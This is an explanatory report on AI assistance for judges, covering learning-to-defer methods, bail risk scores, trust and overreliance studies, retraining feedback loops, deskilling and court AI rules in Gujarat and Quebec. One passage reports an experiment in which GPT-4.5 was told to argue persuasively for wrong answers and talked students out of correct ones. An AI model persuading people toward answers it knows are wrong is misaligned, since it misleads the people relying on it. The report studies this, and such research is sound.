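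Requiring people to answer before they see the tool's advice has worked better when the tool recommends a choice. Ashktorab and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective designs least.

Answering before seeing the tool's figure protects a judge from anchoring on it, but the judge may then cling to that first answer. Participants in both the logic-puzzle and the city-photograph experiments answered first, which may be one reason they rejected so much good advice. The time needed also depends on the task. A bail judge in Utah could record a provisional decision in seconds before opening the risk score. In a contract case with 3,000 pages, the judge would have to read much of the file to give a worthwhile first answer, which is the work the assistant was supposed to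 save.

### Two judges who keep the decision first

Wu reported for the Washington Post in April 2026 (*Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*) that Rodriguez now sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling in areas of law he knows well, after he has decided the case. This goes further than his practice in 2025, when he wrote that he did not use AI drafts in orders he filed. In the election case, he asked Merlin for draft findings only after he had published his own.

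The order of work keeps the draft from suggesting the outcome, but AI can still be used in the earlier stages. Wu reports that Rodriguez usually begins preparing for a hearing with an AI timeline, and may also ask the tool for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. An event missing from the timeline could affect the decision before any drafting begins. Rodriguez says that he also does his own preparation and treats the tool as an extra set of eyes.

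The draft can also contain false facts or quotations, and its reasons may not be the ones that persuaded the judge. In Rodriguez's test in the election case, Merlin's first draft was 12 pages long, and only two or three of them were relevant. He got a much better result with a detailed prompt that asked for factual conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech. That was reasonable after the trial, since he had already ruled on the issue. A judge who used the same prompt before deciding would get a list of evidence for one side. Judges can also discover while writing that their reasons for a decision don't hold together, and a fluent draft may hide this.

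Outsiders have to take the judge's word that he reached his findings before using AI. In 2026 Edith Jones, a judge on the federal appeal court that reviews Rodriguez's rulings, raised his use of AI in a footnote to a decision in the election litigation. She wrote that it was uncertain whether he had used it in that case, but that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgment. eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge* (2026) reprints the footnote and strongly defends Rodriguez. In his own account, published in 2025, Rodriguez says that the drafting test came after his findings.

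Colin Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal in England, told a Law Society conference in September 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put its summary in a judgment, according to Ashfords' *Lord Justice of Appeal uses ChatGPT and put it in his judgment* (2023). He knew the answer because he was about to write the same paragraph himself.

Birss could easily check the paragraph against what he already knew. That protects against a plainly wrong statement of the law, but less well against a recent change he had not heard of or a small error in a paragraph that otherwise says what he expects. The method is also least useful to the judges who most need help, because they don't know the law well enough to check the answer this way. A judge who already knows the law saves a few minutes of typing. Scottish Legal News' *Judge finds ChatGPT 'jolly useful'* reports that Birss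 cautioned against using AI in areas beyond one's expertise.

By May 2026 Birss had moved the tool to the end of the process. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he uploads a finished judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies and unclear passages. The chatbot is not always right, but a mistaken suggestion does no harm unless he accepts it. The remaining danger is that a judge will read a short list of corrections as approval of everything else.

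### A test with judges

These are two judges' descriptions of their own habits, and neither judge measured how many errors they caught. A proper test would use closed or invented cases, because nobody should plant errors in a live one. Each judge would receive some files with sound advice and others with advice containing a known fault, such as a false citation, a misread authority or an omitted email. Researchers would randomly assign each file a way of presenting the advice.

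The researchers would need to count both the sound advice that judges rejected and the faults they missed, because the warning about overconfidence improved one and worsened the other. They should also record which links the judges opened and how long they spent on each file. Experts who had read the whole file would then assess the judges' decisions and reasons. Judges would have to work under their usual time pressure, because almost any display will look good if they have an afternoon to check one memo.

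Such a test is feasible. Suppose judges catch 50% of planted faults with one display and 65% with another. Researchers would need roughly 170 faulty files for each display, or 340 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each judge reviewed eight faulty files and eight sound ones, about 43 judges would be enough. At 45 minutes a file, each judge would spend 12 hours.

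## How a tool can estimate when the judge is the better decider

The designs described so far show the judge advice in every case. A tool could instead show advice only where it is likely to help and leave the other cases to the judge, which researchers call deferral. To do this, the tool must estimate how likely the judge is to be right in each kind of case. A tool has no attitudes, so it can "trust" a judge only in the sense that it acts on this estimate.

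### Comparing two error rates

Older programs withheld an answer whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that this rule ignores how accurate the next decision-maker is, and proposed an alternative they called "learning to defer". In their example, a program that detects skin cancer does badly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting these, the program should give its answer despite its low confidence.

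Let e_T(x) be the chance that the tool is wrong in a case with recorded facts x, and e_J(x) the chance that the judge is wrong without advice. Let c be the cost of the judge's time, measured in mistakes, and let s(x) be 1 if the tool stays silent and 0 if it advises. In simplified form, the objective that Mozannar and Sontag (2020) set out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* is to choose s so as to minimise

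average over all cases of [(1 − s(x)) × e_T(x) + s(x) × (e_J(x) + c)].

Each case contributes one of the two terms, so the tool should advise when

e_T(x) < e_J(x) + c.

In this invented example, a court has 1,000 bail cases of three kinds. It sets c at 0.02, meaning it would accept up to two extra mistakes per hundred cases to spare the judge the work of deciding unaided.

| Kind of case | Cases | Mistakes, tool alone | Mistakes, judge alone | What the tool does |
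|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long criminal record | 400 | 80 (20%) | 120 (30%) | Advises |
| Short record, detailed police statement | 400 | 140 (35%) | 100 (25%) | Stays silent |
| Some record, brief police statement | 200 | 56 (28%) | 54 (27%) | Advises |
| Total | 1,000 | 276 | 274 | |

In the third kind of case the judge is slightly better, but the tool still advises because its 28% error rate is less than the judge's 27% plus the 2% for c. If the decision follows the tool whenever it advises, the total falls to 80 + 100 + 56, or 236 mistakes. If c were zero, the tool would leave the third kind to the judge as well, and the total would be 234. A court might well refuse to accept two more wrong bail decisions to save the judge's time. If the tool is a language model that writes a long memo, c could be negative, since checking the memo may take longer than deciding without it.

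The figure of 236 depends on the tool's answer becoming the decision, as Madras and colleagues and Mozannar and Sontag assume. But a judge can override the tool. In Wisconsin, the PSA printout removed only about a fifth of the disagreements between the judge and the recommendation. If the judge in this example followed the tool in a random fifth of disagreements, selective advice would reduce the total only to about 266. Advice in every case would leave it at 274, because new errors in the second kind of case would cancel the corrections in the first.

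Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found something similar in fact-checking. Once the AI decided some claims alone, showing its predictions to the people checking the rest added negligible benefit. Courts that keep a judge in charge of every decision cannot get the larger gain from automation.

### How a tool learns when to defer

Mozannar and Sontag train the tool on past cases for which they have the recorded facts, the right answer and the expert's decision. The program gives a probability to each possible answer and to one extra option, "leave it to the expert". Its penalty in each case is

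−log p(right answer) − k × log p(leave it to the expert),

where k is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The program therefore lowers its penalty by favouring the right answer and, where experts tend to be right, by favouring deferral. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution to this training problem follows the rule above, with c at zero.

A developer could instead build the risk score first and then compare its confidence with a separate estimate of the judge's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can make poor use of a simple tool, because the tool is fitted to all cases when it could be fitted mainly to those the expert handles badly. But a score fitted mainly to those cases may be poor in the cases left to the judge, so a court could not safely start showing it in every case.

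Madras and colleagues tested their method on COMPAS data about reoffending, with a second program in place of the judge. This simulated judge was wrong in 24% of cases and the basic tool in 29%. In one test, the researchers reversed 30% of the simulated judge's decisions about defendants who were younger than average. The tool learned to leave more cases to the simulated judge when defendants were older and fewer when they were younger. The best combinations of the tool and the simulated judge made fewer mistakes than either did alone.

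The simulated judge was given information no real judge has, because it included whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently, which is part of the answer. The test shows that the method can find a weakness researchers have planted, but not how much real judges' knowledge would contribute.

Later work has mostly extended the mathematics. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers moved from tools that defer to one expert to tools that choose among several. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary while the tool is still learning, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers advice that depends on which expert will receive it. Both problems would arise in a court where several judges share the work.

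### A test with bail predictions

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested selective advice on 1,096 online participants. Each participant read descriptions of 50 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the terms of release. One program predicted the risk. A second program used the facts about the defendant, that prediction and the participant's own first estimate to decide whether to show the prediction. It was trained on 6,250 estimates by other people and had no record of the participant's past accuracy.

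The score in the table is 1 minus the squared gap between the final estimate and the outcome, averaged over all estimates. The outcome counts as 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. In the last two columns, any estimate above 30% counts as "high risk".

| When participants saw the prediction | Score | Adopted it exactly | Harmless people rated high risk | Violators rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
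| Never | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the second program chose | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it was closer than their own | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Selective advice did significantly better than constant advice, but constant advice had already achieved 0.051 of the 0.062 gain over no advice. With selective advice, people rated far fewer harmless defendants as high risk but missed more of those who broke the terms, so a court mainly worried about bad releases might prefer constant advice. The last row is an upper limit that no real tool could reach, because the researchers used the known outcomes to decide when to show the prediction.

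Noti and Chen deliberately kept the two programs separate. The first is designed only to predict risk accurately, so its design does not encourage exaggerating a risk to push someone towards a better decision.

### Showing advice only where it improves decisions

A judge may ignore good advice, or learn something useful from a weak tool. Comparing the tool's accuracy with the judge's can therefore give the wrong answer about when the tool should advise. Ben-Michael and colleagues take the more direct approach of comparing the judge's mistakes with and without advice.

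Their rule applies the comparison they made for the whole trial to defendants with particular risk scores. The court should show the advice wherever it leads to fewer weighted mistakes. Suppose that, per hundred people with certain scores, the advice prevents five releases that would have gone wrong and two that would have gone well. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the advice leads to three fewer mistakes per hundred, so the judge should see it.

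The Wisconsin cases fell into many combinations of scores, so some groups were very small. A rule fitted to each group separately would mostly reflect chance. The researchers therefore considered only rules that change in one direction as the scores rise. For example, a rule that shows the advice at one combination of scores must also show it at every higher combination.

For new arrests, the best rule was to show the judge the PSA only when both six-point scores were relatively high and the violence flag was raised, so in the great majority of cases the judge would not have seen it. The estimated gain over never showing the PSA was one fewer mistake per hundred cases, which the researchers call relatively small. The gain may be smaller in new cases, since they chose the rule that looked best in these data. The rule also relies on the violence flag, which has predicted poorly elsewhere.

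Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked when the judge should follow the PSA. No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the unknown outcomes no longer cancel out. The researchers assumed the worst about those outcomes and recommended following the PSA only where it would still do better than the judge. These were again the cases with high scores and the flag raised, and the recommendation would lead to about four fewer mistakes per thousand cases.

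### Why a judge's accuracy is hard to estimate

A tool needs many decisions to estimate how accurate one judge is. If the judge is wrong in 25% of one kind of case, estimating that error rate to within five percentage points takes about 290 cases with known answers. Doing this for three kinds of case would take nearly 900. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, whose mistakes tend to follow common patterns. A pooled estimate would suit most judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, but it would underrate the one in ten whose overrides improved on the tool.

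Pooling does not solve the problem of selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the available data come from the system that researchers want to improve. Noti and Chen could use only defendants whom courts had released. A tool that learned about judges from such data would miss their needless detentions. A very strict judge would look accurate, so the tool would give no advice to the judge who most needed to know that a defendant was low risk. The rule from the Wisconsin trial avoids this error because the trial randomly assigned which cases came with advice.

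A tool also has difficulty estimating when the judge is the better decider if the answer depends on facts that only the judge sees. In the bail example, the judge is wrong in 25% of cases with a detailed police statement. That average could combine an error rate of 10% in the half of files with a telling detail and 40% in the other half. If the tool is wrong in 35% of both, its advice would help in the second half, but it cannot separate the halves if it never reads the statements. Asking for the judge's own estimate first, as Noti and Chen did with their participants, would give the tool some of this information indirectly.

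Judges may also decide differently once they start receiving advice, so an earlier estimate of their unaided accuracy may no longer hold. Noti and Chen's participants began to imitate the algorithm when they saw its prediction every time. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, but people without advice did so in 10.5% of their estimates, and these were more accurate than their other estimates. People who always received advice almost stopped predicting zero, while those who received it selectively still did so 11.0% of the time.

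Among participants who saw the prediction at random times, those who saw it less often followed it more. Rare advice may seem more valuable, although the researchers did not establish the reason. Participants followed randomly timed advice nearly as often as advice the program had chosen to show, so they were probably not responding mainly to the quality of the advice. A tool that rarely gives advice could therefore increase overreliance when its advice is wrong.

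### When silence carries a message

Simulations of deferral usually assume that a person who gets no advice decides as if the tool did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. They read descriptions of hospital patients who might have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and decided how to treat them. An AI model rated the likelihood of each disease. For one group, the researchers replaced the model's wrong ratings, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you".

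For the ratings at issue, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the model's mistakes. Hiding the mistakes partly restored their accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message left more sick patients untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. They may have taken the lack of a prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though everyone in this group had ticked a box confirming that the model might have predicted that the patient did.

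A bail judge could make the same mistake with a printout that gave a score for missed court dates but left the score for new arrests blank. Withholding a prediction does not always do harm, however. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife conservation data, people became more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction.

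Judges are sometimes right to draw a conclusion from a missing printout. If Dane County adopted the rule from its trial, judges could tell whether a defendant was among the riskiest by whether they received a printout. They couldn't do this during the trial because chance determined which cases had one. The estimated gain of one fewer mistake per hundred might therefore disappear, or grow, once judges worked out the rule.

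### Profiling judges

None of these studies reports a court that uses deferral. Ben-Michael and colleagues derived their rule from data the trial had already collected. The closest thing in practice is a technical gap in Utah that is unrelated to the judge's ability. Imai and colleagues explain that the software there could not produce a PSA for people with certain out-of-state records it could not read.

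A court that adopted deferral would have to decide whether to keep an accuracy estimate for each judge. Keeping these estimates could threaten judicial independence. A ministry or court president might use them to decide promotions, and judges who expected this would have a reason to follow the tool even when they thought it was wrong. Lawyers who obtained the estimates could try to steer cases towards favourable judges. If the estimates counted only new offences, they would also treat lawful mercy as error. Two defendants with identical records could also have judges who received different information, because the tool rated one judge more highly.

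France's justice reform act of March 2019 restricts this kind of analysis. It forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles could lead people to pressure judges or choose courts strategically. A company that built a deferral tool from named judges' published decisions would probably break this law. It is less clear whether the law would stop a court from analysing its own internal records, because the ban is part of the rules on publishing judgments.

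A tool can decide when to defer to a judge without keeping a file on each one. A court can pool all its judges' decisions, without names, to estimate their accuracy on each type of case, although in a court with a single bail judge the result is still a profile of that judge. Noti and Chen's approach needs only the judge's first view of the case at hand. If a court does estimate each judge's accuracy, it can show the estimate only to that judge, but this protects independence only if superiors have no power to demand it.

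Estimates by type of case are the best place to start. Few judges decide enough cases for a reliable individual estimate, so most courts would lose little by not making one. The minority of skilled judges would receive some advice they don't need, but they could still override it.

Some judges may also object to a program that controls what they can see. A court could address this by hiding the score at first and letting the judge open it at any time. The court would then have to record when judges open the score, because the advice is no longer selective if they always do.

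## How judges and tools change over many cases

A tool that defers to judges relies on an estimate of how they decided past cases, and a judge's trust in a tool also comes from past cases, so either can become outdated. Judges in Virginia seemed to use risk scores less over the years, but nobody established whether they had found weaknesses in the scores or gone back to old habits.

### What judges find out about their decisions

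To learn from experience, judges have to find out which of their decisions were wrong. In bail cases they find out late and, because of selective labels, only about people they released. In the earlier invented example, judges without advice could learn of at most 140 of their 380 mistakes, and each one would give them a reason to be stricter. Their view of a tool would also be biased, because they could see when its recommendations to release were wrong but not when its recommendations to detain were.

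Judges get feedback on legal questions mainly through appeals. An average judge in Pakistan's district courts can expect about two appeals a month at the current appeal rate. The judge's other cases that month, more than a hundred, reveal little about whether an assistant described the law correctly. An appeal court reviews the judgment, not the memo behind it, so the judge still has to work out whether the tool caused any mistake the court finds.

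Immediate feedback can make a large difference to how accurately people predict reoffending. In 2018 Dressel and Farid reported that online volunteers predicted it about as well as COMPAS, with 62% of predictions correct compared with 65%. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) points out that judges don't get the feedback these volunteers had. The volunteers read 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and after each prediction they learned whether they were right and saw a running score. Lin and colleagues ran new versions of the experiment with 645 people and gave this feedback to only some of them.

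| Event to predict | Share of defendants | Correct with feedback | Correct without | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% |

On Dressel and Farid's original task, feedback added only two points, so it explains little of their result. Feedback mattered far more for predicting violent rearrest, which is rare. People without it greatly overestimated that risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare violent rearrest was. So showing judges the local rearrest rate on screen would probably be a poor substitute for showing them their own results. Even with feedback, people did worse than if they had always predicted no violent rearrest, which would have been right 89% of the time.

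### Learning how far to trust a tool

People also need feedback to judge an adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the experiment most relevant to judges, the model argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence.

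Among students who learned the right answer after each conversation, 67% gave up a correct answer to agree with the model that had been right before, and 21% did so with the model that had been wrong before. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. Feedback taught students which model had the better record, but it did not help them notice when that model was wrong, and they gave in to it more often than students without feedback did. A judge may likewise be more likely to accept a tool's mistake after the tool has worked well for a year.

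The students without feedback were somewhat aware of the difference. In an earlier experiment, they rated the reliable model as wrong less often than the unreliable one, at 3.0 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale. But on the last question, which they had been least sure about, about 90% followed the model, whether it was the reliable one or not. Their own knowledge protected them somewhat on questions they had answered confidently. On the opening question of the first two experiments, 84% of those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer when it was right, and 57% did when it was wrong. A judge may likewise catch bad advice in a familiar area of law but miss it elsewhere.

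The participants were students, and the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The model was also wrong four times in a row, which should be easy to notice. A court's AI assistant would make fewer errors, spread over many months, so a judge would need much longer to learn how reliable it is.

Other experiments used legal tasks. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with AI advice. The researchers varied the model's accuracy and whether its explanations were human-like. Participants trusted the accurate model more. Their stated trust in it rose over the 20 cases, and their reliance on it did not decline. Human-like explanations made no difference overall but increased trust in the accurate model. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) reports comparable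 results from a replication.

They also found that trust in earlier cases was linked to reliance in later ones, and that reliance in earlier cases was linked to later trust. If the second link is causal, a judge who follows a tool for lack of time might come to trust it simply because they have followed it.

The timing of an error also affects how much people rely on advice. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice. The advice contained an error either early or late in the series. Trust fell after both early and late errors but quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after the early error, and it also recovered. The researchers suggest that a good record makes people more tolerant of a later mistake.

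A judge's first impression of a tool depends partly on luck. If a tool is right 90% of the time, 41% of judges will get at least one wrong answer among their first five (1 − 0.9⁵). If trust recovered quickly after an error, the difference between these judges and the rest would soon disappear. However, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis that combines several of these experiments with longer studies, found that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour and leave them relying too much or too little for a time after a system's performance changes. People who knew a system well also became more tolerant of its errors, which may not always be appropriate, according to the thesis.

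A tool might respond to such swings in trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people's reliance on an AI assistant depended strongly on how much they trusted it at the start of an interaction. When trust was very high or very low, inappropriate reliance fell if the assistant gave different explanations or slowed the exchange down. A court that used this approach would need to track each judge's trust, which raises the same worries about profiling as deferral does.

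### Retraining on outcomes the tool influenced

The PSA does not learn from the cases it helps decide. Its points change only if the developers estimate them again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the points seem to come from an ordinary statistical model with rounded results. Other tools are retrained regularly on recent cases, including decisions the tools themselves influenced.

Suppose a court sees 1,000 new defendants of a certain kind in each round, and 30% of them would miss court if released. Half have a relative who will bring them to court, and 50 of these 500 would miss it, compared with 250 of the other 500. The judges can see who has such a relative, but the tool has no record of it. The tool recommends detention when its estimate of the risk is above 20%, and after each round the developers replace that estimate with the share of released defendants who missed court.

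| Round | Tool's estimate | Recommendation | Released | Missed court | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Detain | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | Release | 800 | 200 | 25% |

In round 1 the tool recommends detention, and the judges follow it except where there is a relative, so they release the 500 safest people. The developers see a risk of 10% among those released and conclude that the tool was too strict. In round 2 the tool recommends release, and the judges also release 300 riskier people. The estimate rises to 25%, so the tool will recommend detention again in round 3. The estimate changed even though the defendants did not. It was low after round 1 because the judges had selected well, and the advice based on it then weakened their selection.

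Using data from all earlier rounds would make the swings smaller, and recording whether there was a relative would address their cause. A wrong estimate that stays the same is harder to notice than one that swings. If the judges had detained all 1,000 people, there would be no new outcomes, so an estimate that was far too high would stay in place indefinitely.

### Treating overrides as corrections

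Where outcomes are missing, developers may instead train a tool on the judge's final decisions, so that each override counts as a correction. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) analyses this arrangement using a function that relates a model's accuracy to the accuracy of the people who decide with its help. Retraining on people's decisions improves the model if those decisions are more accurate than its own. But if a bad model makes people's decisions worse, the next model is trained on those decisions and performance can keep falling.

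A simple version of the function shows where the turning point lies. In yes-or-no cases, let a be the share of cases in which the tool is right. Let k be the share of its wrong answers that judges override, and m the share of its right answers that they override by mistake. The final decisions are then right in a share of cases equal to

a − m × a + k × (1 − a).

Suppose judges override 30% of a tool's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the tool is right in 80% of cases, the final decisions are right in 78%. A tool that learned to reproduce those decisions exactly would start the next round at 78%, and the same judges would bring it down to 76.8%. A tool that started at 60% would rise to 66% and then 69.6%. Over more rounds, both would move towards 75%, which is 30 ÷ (30 + 10). Training on these judges' decisions would therefore improve a tool that starts below 75% but worsen one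 that starts above it, even though the judges override wrong answers at three times the rate of right ones.

Real tools do not copy every decision exactly. Judges' random mistakes mostly average out in training, but the habits they share do not. The less skilled bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. A tool trained on their overrides would learn to do the same, and every judge in the court would then get advice with that error, including judges who had not made it themselves.

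### How a language-model assistant changes

A language-model assistant can change in ways a judge may not notice, such as when the software stores the judge's edits as preferences. Suppose a judge deletes the paragraph on reasonable notice from three drafts because notice did not matter in those cases. If the assistant records that the judge prefers shorter drafts without that paragraph, it may also omit it from a draft in a dispute over late deliveries, where notice could decide the case. An edit can reflect taste, the facts of one case or a mistake about the law, and the edited text does not show which. A court could limit stored preferences to style and let the judge see and delete them.

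The supplier or the court may also update the database the assistant searches. The model stays the same, but its answers can improve when a new leading case is added. They can also get worse. JudgeGPT sends its model only the ten passages that best match a question, so new passages can displace an older one that mattered. If a judgment with an invented rule enters the database, the assistant can later cite it, and the footnote will lead to a real judgment that states the rule. Investors had already cited the CorMedix ruling in another case before the judge withdrew it.

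A new model from the supplier does more than any other change to make a judge's experience with a tool out of date. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the share of false citations rose more than fivefold between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. A judge who had checked dozens of drafts and sensibly decided to check fewer would be relying on the record of a model no longer in use. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, describe the reverse problem, in which people who cannot judge a tool's accuracy for themselves may not regain lost trust even after the tool improves.

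### Loss of skill

People can lose a skill they stop practising, and beginners who always have help may never acquire it. Some evidence of loss comes from a study of Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

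*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning in which 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, worked with a software library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a test afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. Some people with the assistant did well, mainly by asking it to explain ideas.

Nobody has published a comparable measurement for judges or clerks, so fears about courts are still based on analogy. The fear is reasonable for clerks. Someone who learns the job from AI summaries may never practise reading 3,000 pages to find one email, and a judge needs that skill to notice what a summary left out. Today's judges learned it before these tools existed. If some of today's clerks become judges without it, the effect may not appear for ten or twenty years. Losing some other skills, such as formatting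 citations by hand, would hardly matter.

For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 designers at an advertising company that had used a program to score their designs for more than four years. The program made work more efficient but sometimes conflicted with the designers' own judgement. Interviews cannot show whether the designers would now design better or worse without the program.

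To detect a loss of skill, a court would have to test people without the tool, starting before it arrives. Clerks could read closed files with a known trap, such as an email that changes the case, and repeat the exercise with different files each year. If they found 70% of the traps at first and 60% two years later, the court would need roughly 360 files in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, or eight files each for 45 clerks. It would also need a comparison group without the tool, since rising caseloads could cause the same decline. Such groups are disappearing as general chatbots spread. In Pakistan, more than half of the judges in the control group already used some AI system every week.

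### Procedures for learning together

The easiest way for courts to collect better information than ordinary casework provides is to record why a judge overrode a recommendation. A short list of reasons would be enough: a wrong input, a fact the tool lacks, disagreement with the local rule, or a reason unrelated to risk, such as mercy. Only the first two concern the prediction, so developers should leave the others out of any retraining. New Jersey, which uses the PSA throughout the state, already requires judges to explain in the release order why they departed from a recommendation. A court could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the judge agreed, to avoid making agreement the easier choice.

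Reviewing disagreements would show whether the tool or the judges should change. Each month, a few judges could read 20 files in which the decision differed from the recommendation, without knowing the outcome or which colleague made the decision. In Utah, a review could show whether judges who imposed cash bail against the recommendation saw risks in the officers' statements or thought the local rule too lenient. The sample should also include cases in which the judge and the tool agreed, because overreliance occurs in those cases. None of the court studies described so far reports a regular review like this.

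A court can check whether a tool still makes a difference by withholding its advice at random in a small share of cases. Dane County and the four Utah counties did this, but only for the length of a trial. Suppose a court with 10,000 bail cases a year withheld the score in 1,000 of them every year. One year's cases would give a margin of error of just under five points, under the assumptions of the earlier invented example, where two groups of 1,000 gave about six. Five years of cases would reduce the margin to about two points, as long as the tool stayed the same. The cases without advice would also show how well judges decide unaided, information that a deferral tool needs. Some defendants would miss out on any benefit the score brings, but so far no trial has shown a clear reduction in errors.

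Regular unaided work keeps a skill in use but doesn't measure how good someone is at it. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to give pilots practice in flying by hand. A court could ask clerks to prepare every tenth file without AI. The judge Colin Birss gets a similar effect by finishing a judgment before he uploads it, but no court is known to require this.

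Judges can learn whether what they know about a tool still applies if the court re-tests it after each update. For a language-model assistant, the court would keep a set of questions with known answers and run them on the new version before anyone uses it. About 200 citations from each version would usually be enough to detect a rise in false ones as large as the one Liu and colleagues found. The court should keep some of the questions secret so that suppliers cannot prepare for them. Its contract should require notice of updates and let the court stay on the old version until the test is finished. For risk scores, the nearest equivalent is Bernalillo County's studies of the PSA in 2021 and 2024. Multnomah County has acted on this kind of evidence by leaving the violence flag off the report its judges receive.

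Courts that use language-model assistants should start by re-testing each new model. This requires no live cases or data on individual judges, and it can be finished in days, whereas it might take years to learn from appeals that a new model is worse.

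## Rules on checking, disclosure and responsibility

Testing an AI tool is a job for a court as an institution, but in the rules they issued in 2025 and 2026, courts mostly placed duties on individual judges. They forbade some uses of AI, told judges to check the output when they used it for other tasks, and held judges responsible for whatever they signed.

The earlier test of when checking is worthwhile, p × L > c, helps predict what such rules will change. A warning can raise p, the judge's estimate of the chance of an error, and the threat of discipline adds to L, the harm if a passage is wrong. Neither reduces c, the time checking takes. If the judge obeys a ban, the calculation is unnecessary because the judge never sees the passage.

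### Bans on particular tasks

On 4 April 2026 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, issued an AI policy for itself and the lower courts it supervises. TaxGuru, an Indian tax and law website, reprints the text. Judges may not use AI for any part of deciding a case, including bail and sentencing, which would rule out a risk score such as the PSA. They also may not use it to sort evidence, to summarise testimony, or to write a judgment, even one they review afterwards.

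Gujarat's judges may still use AI to look for precedents, to outline a judgment that they then rewrite, to improve the language of their own drafts, and to translate or transcribe. They must check every citation against the full text, and they may not treat correct formatting as evidence that a case exists. The rule on formatting covers the kind of mistake made in Vijayawada, where a trial judge believed four invented references because they looked genuine. A ban on AI drafting would not have prevented her mistake if she used the tool only to find authorities. Two days after Gujarat, the High Court of Punjab and Haryana told its judges to avoid AI for legal research too, according to News Arena India (2026).

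Permitted and forbidden help are sometimes hard to tell apart. An outline affects which issue a judge considers first, and a list of precedents affects which ones the judge reads. Both can influence a decision that the judge sincerely believes was made without help.

The Gujarat High Court treats any breach of its AI rules for judges as misconduct and does not accept AI use as a defence, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. Those rules do not cover every official who decides cases. In August the court dealt with a state tax officer who had used AI to draft an order and relied on judgments that did not exist. It warned the tax authorities that violating separate AI safeguards would be contempt of court, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*.

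Quebec's courts set similar limits in joint guidelines in 2026, months after a newspaper found references to non-existent cases in a judge's decision. Global News reports that judges may not use generative AI for legal reasoning, for assessing evidence, or for drafting the parts of a decision that contain either. They may use it to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, or to find information in sources they specify. But Quebec has no approved secure tool, and the guidelines advise judges not to give AI tools draft judgments or notes on pending cases. Until the courts provide a tool, judges can therefore submit little of their own writing for correction.

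The Quebec guidelines also forbid any use of AI whose purpose or effect is to determine the outcome. Judges know why they are using AI, but they may not notice when it affects their decision. The American judges who lowered their awards after seeing a hopeless $75,000 motion presumably did not know that it had influenced them.

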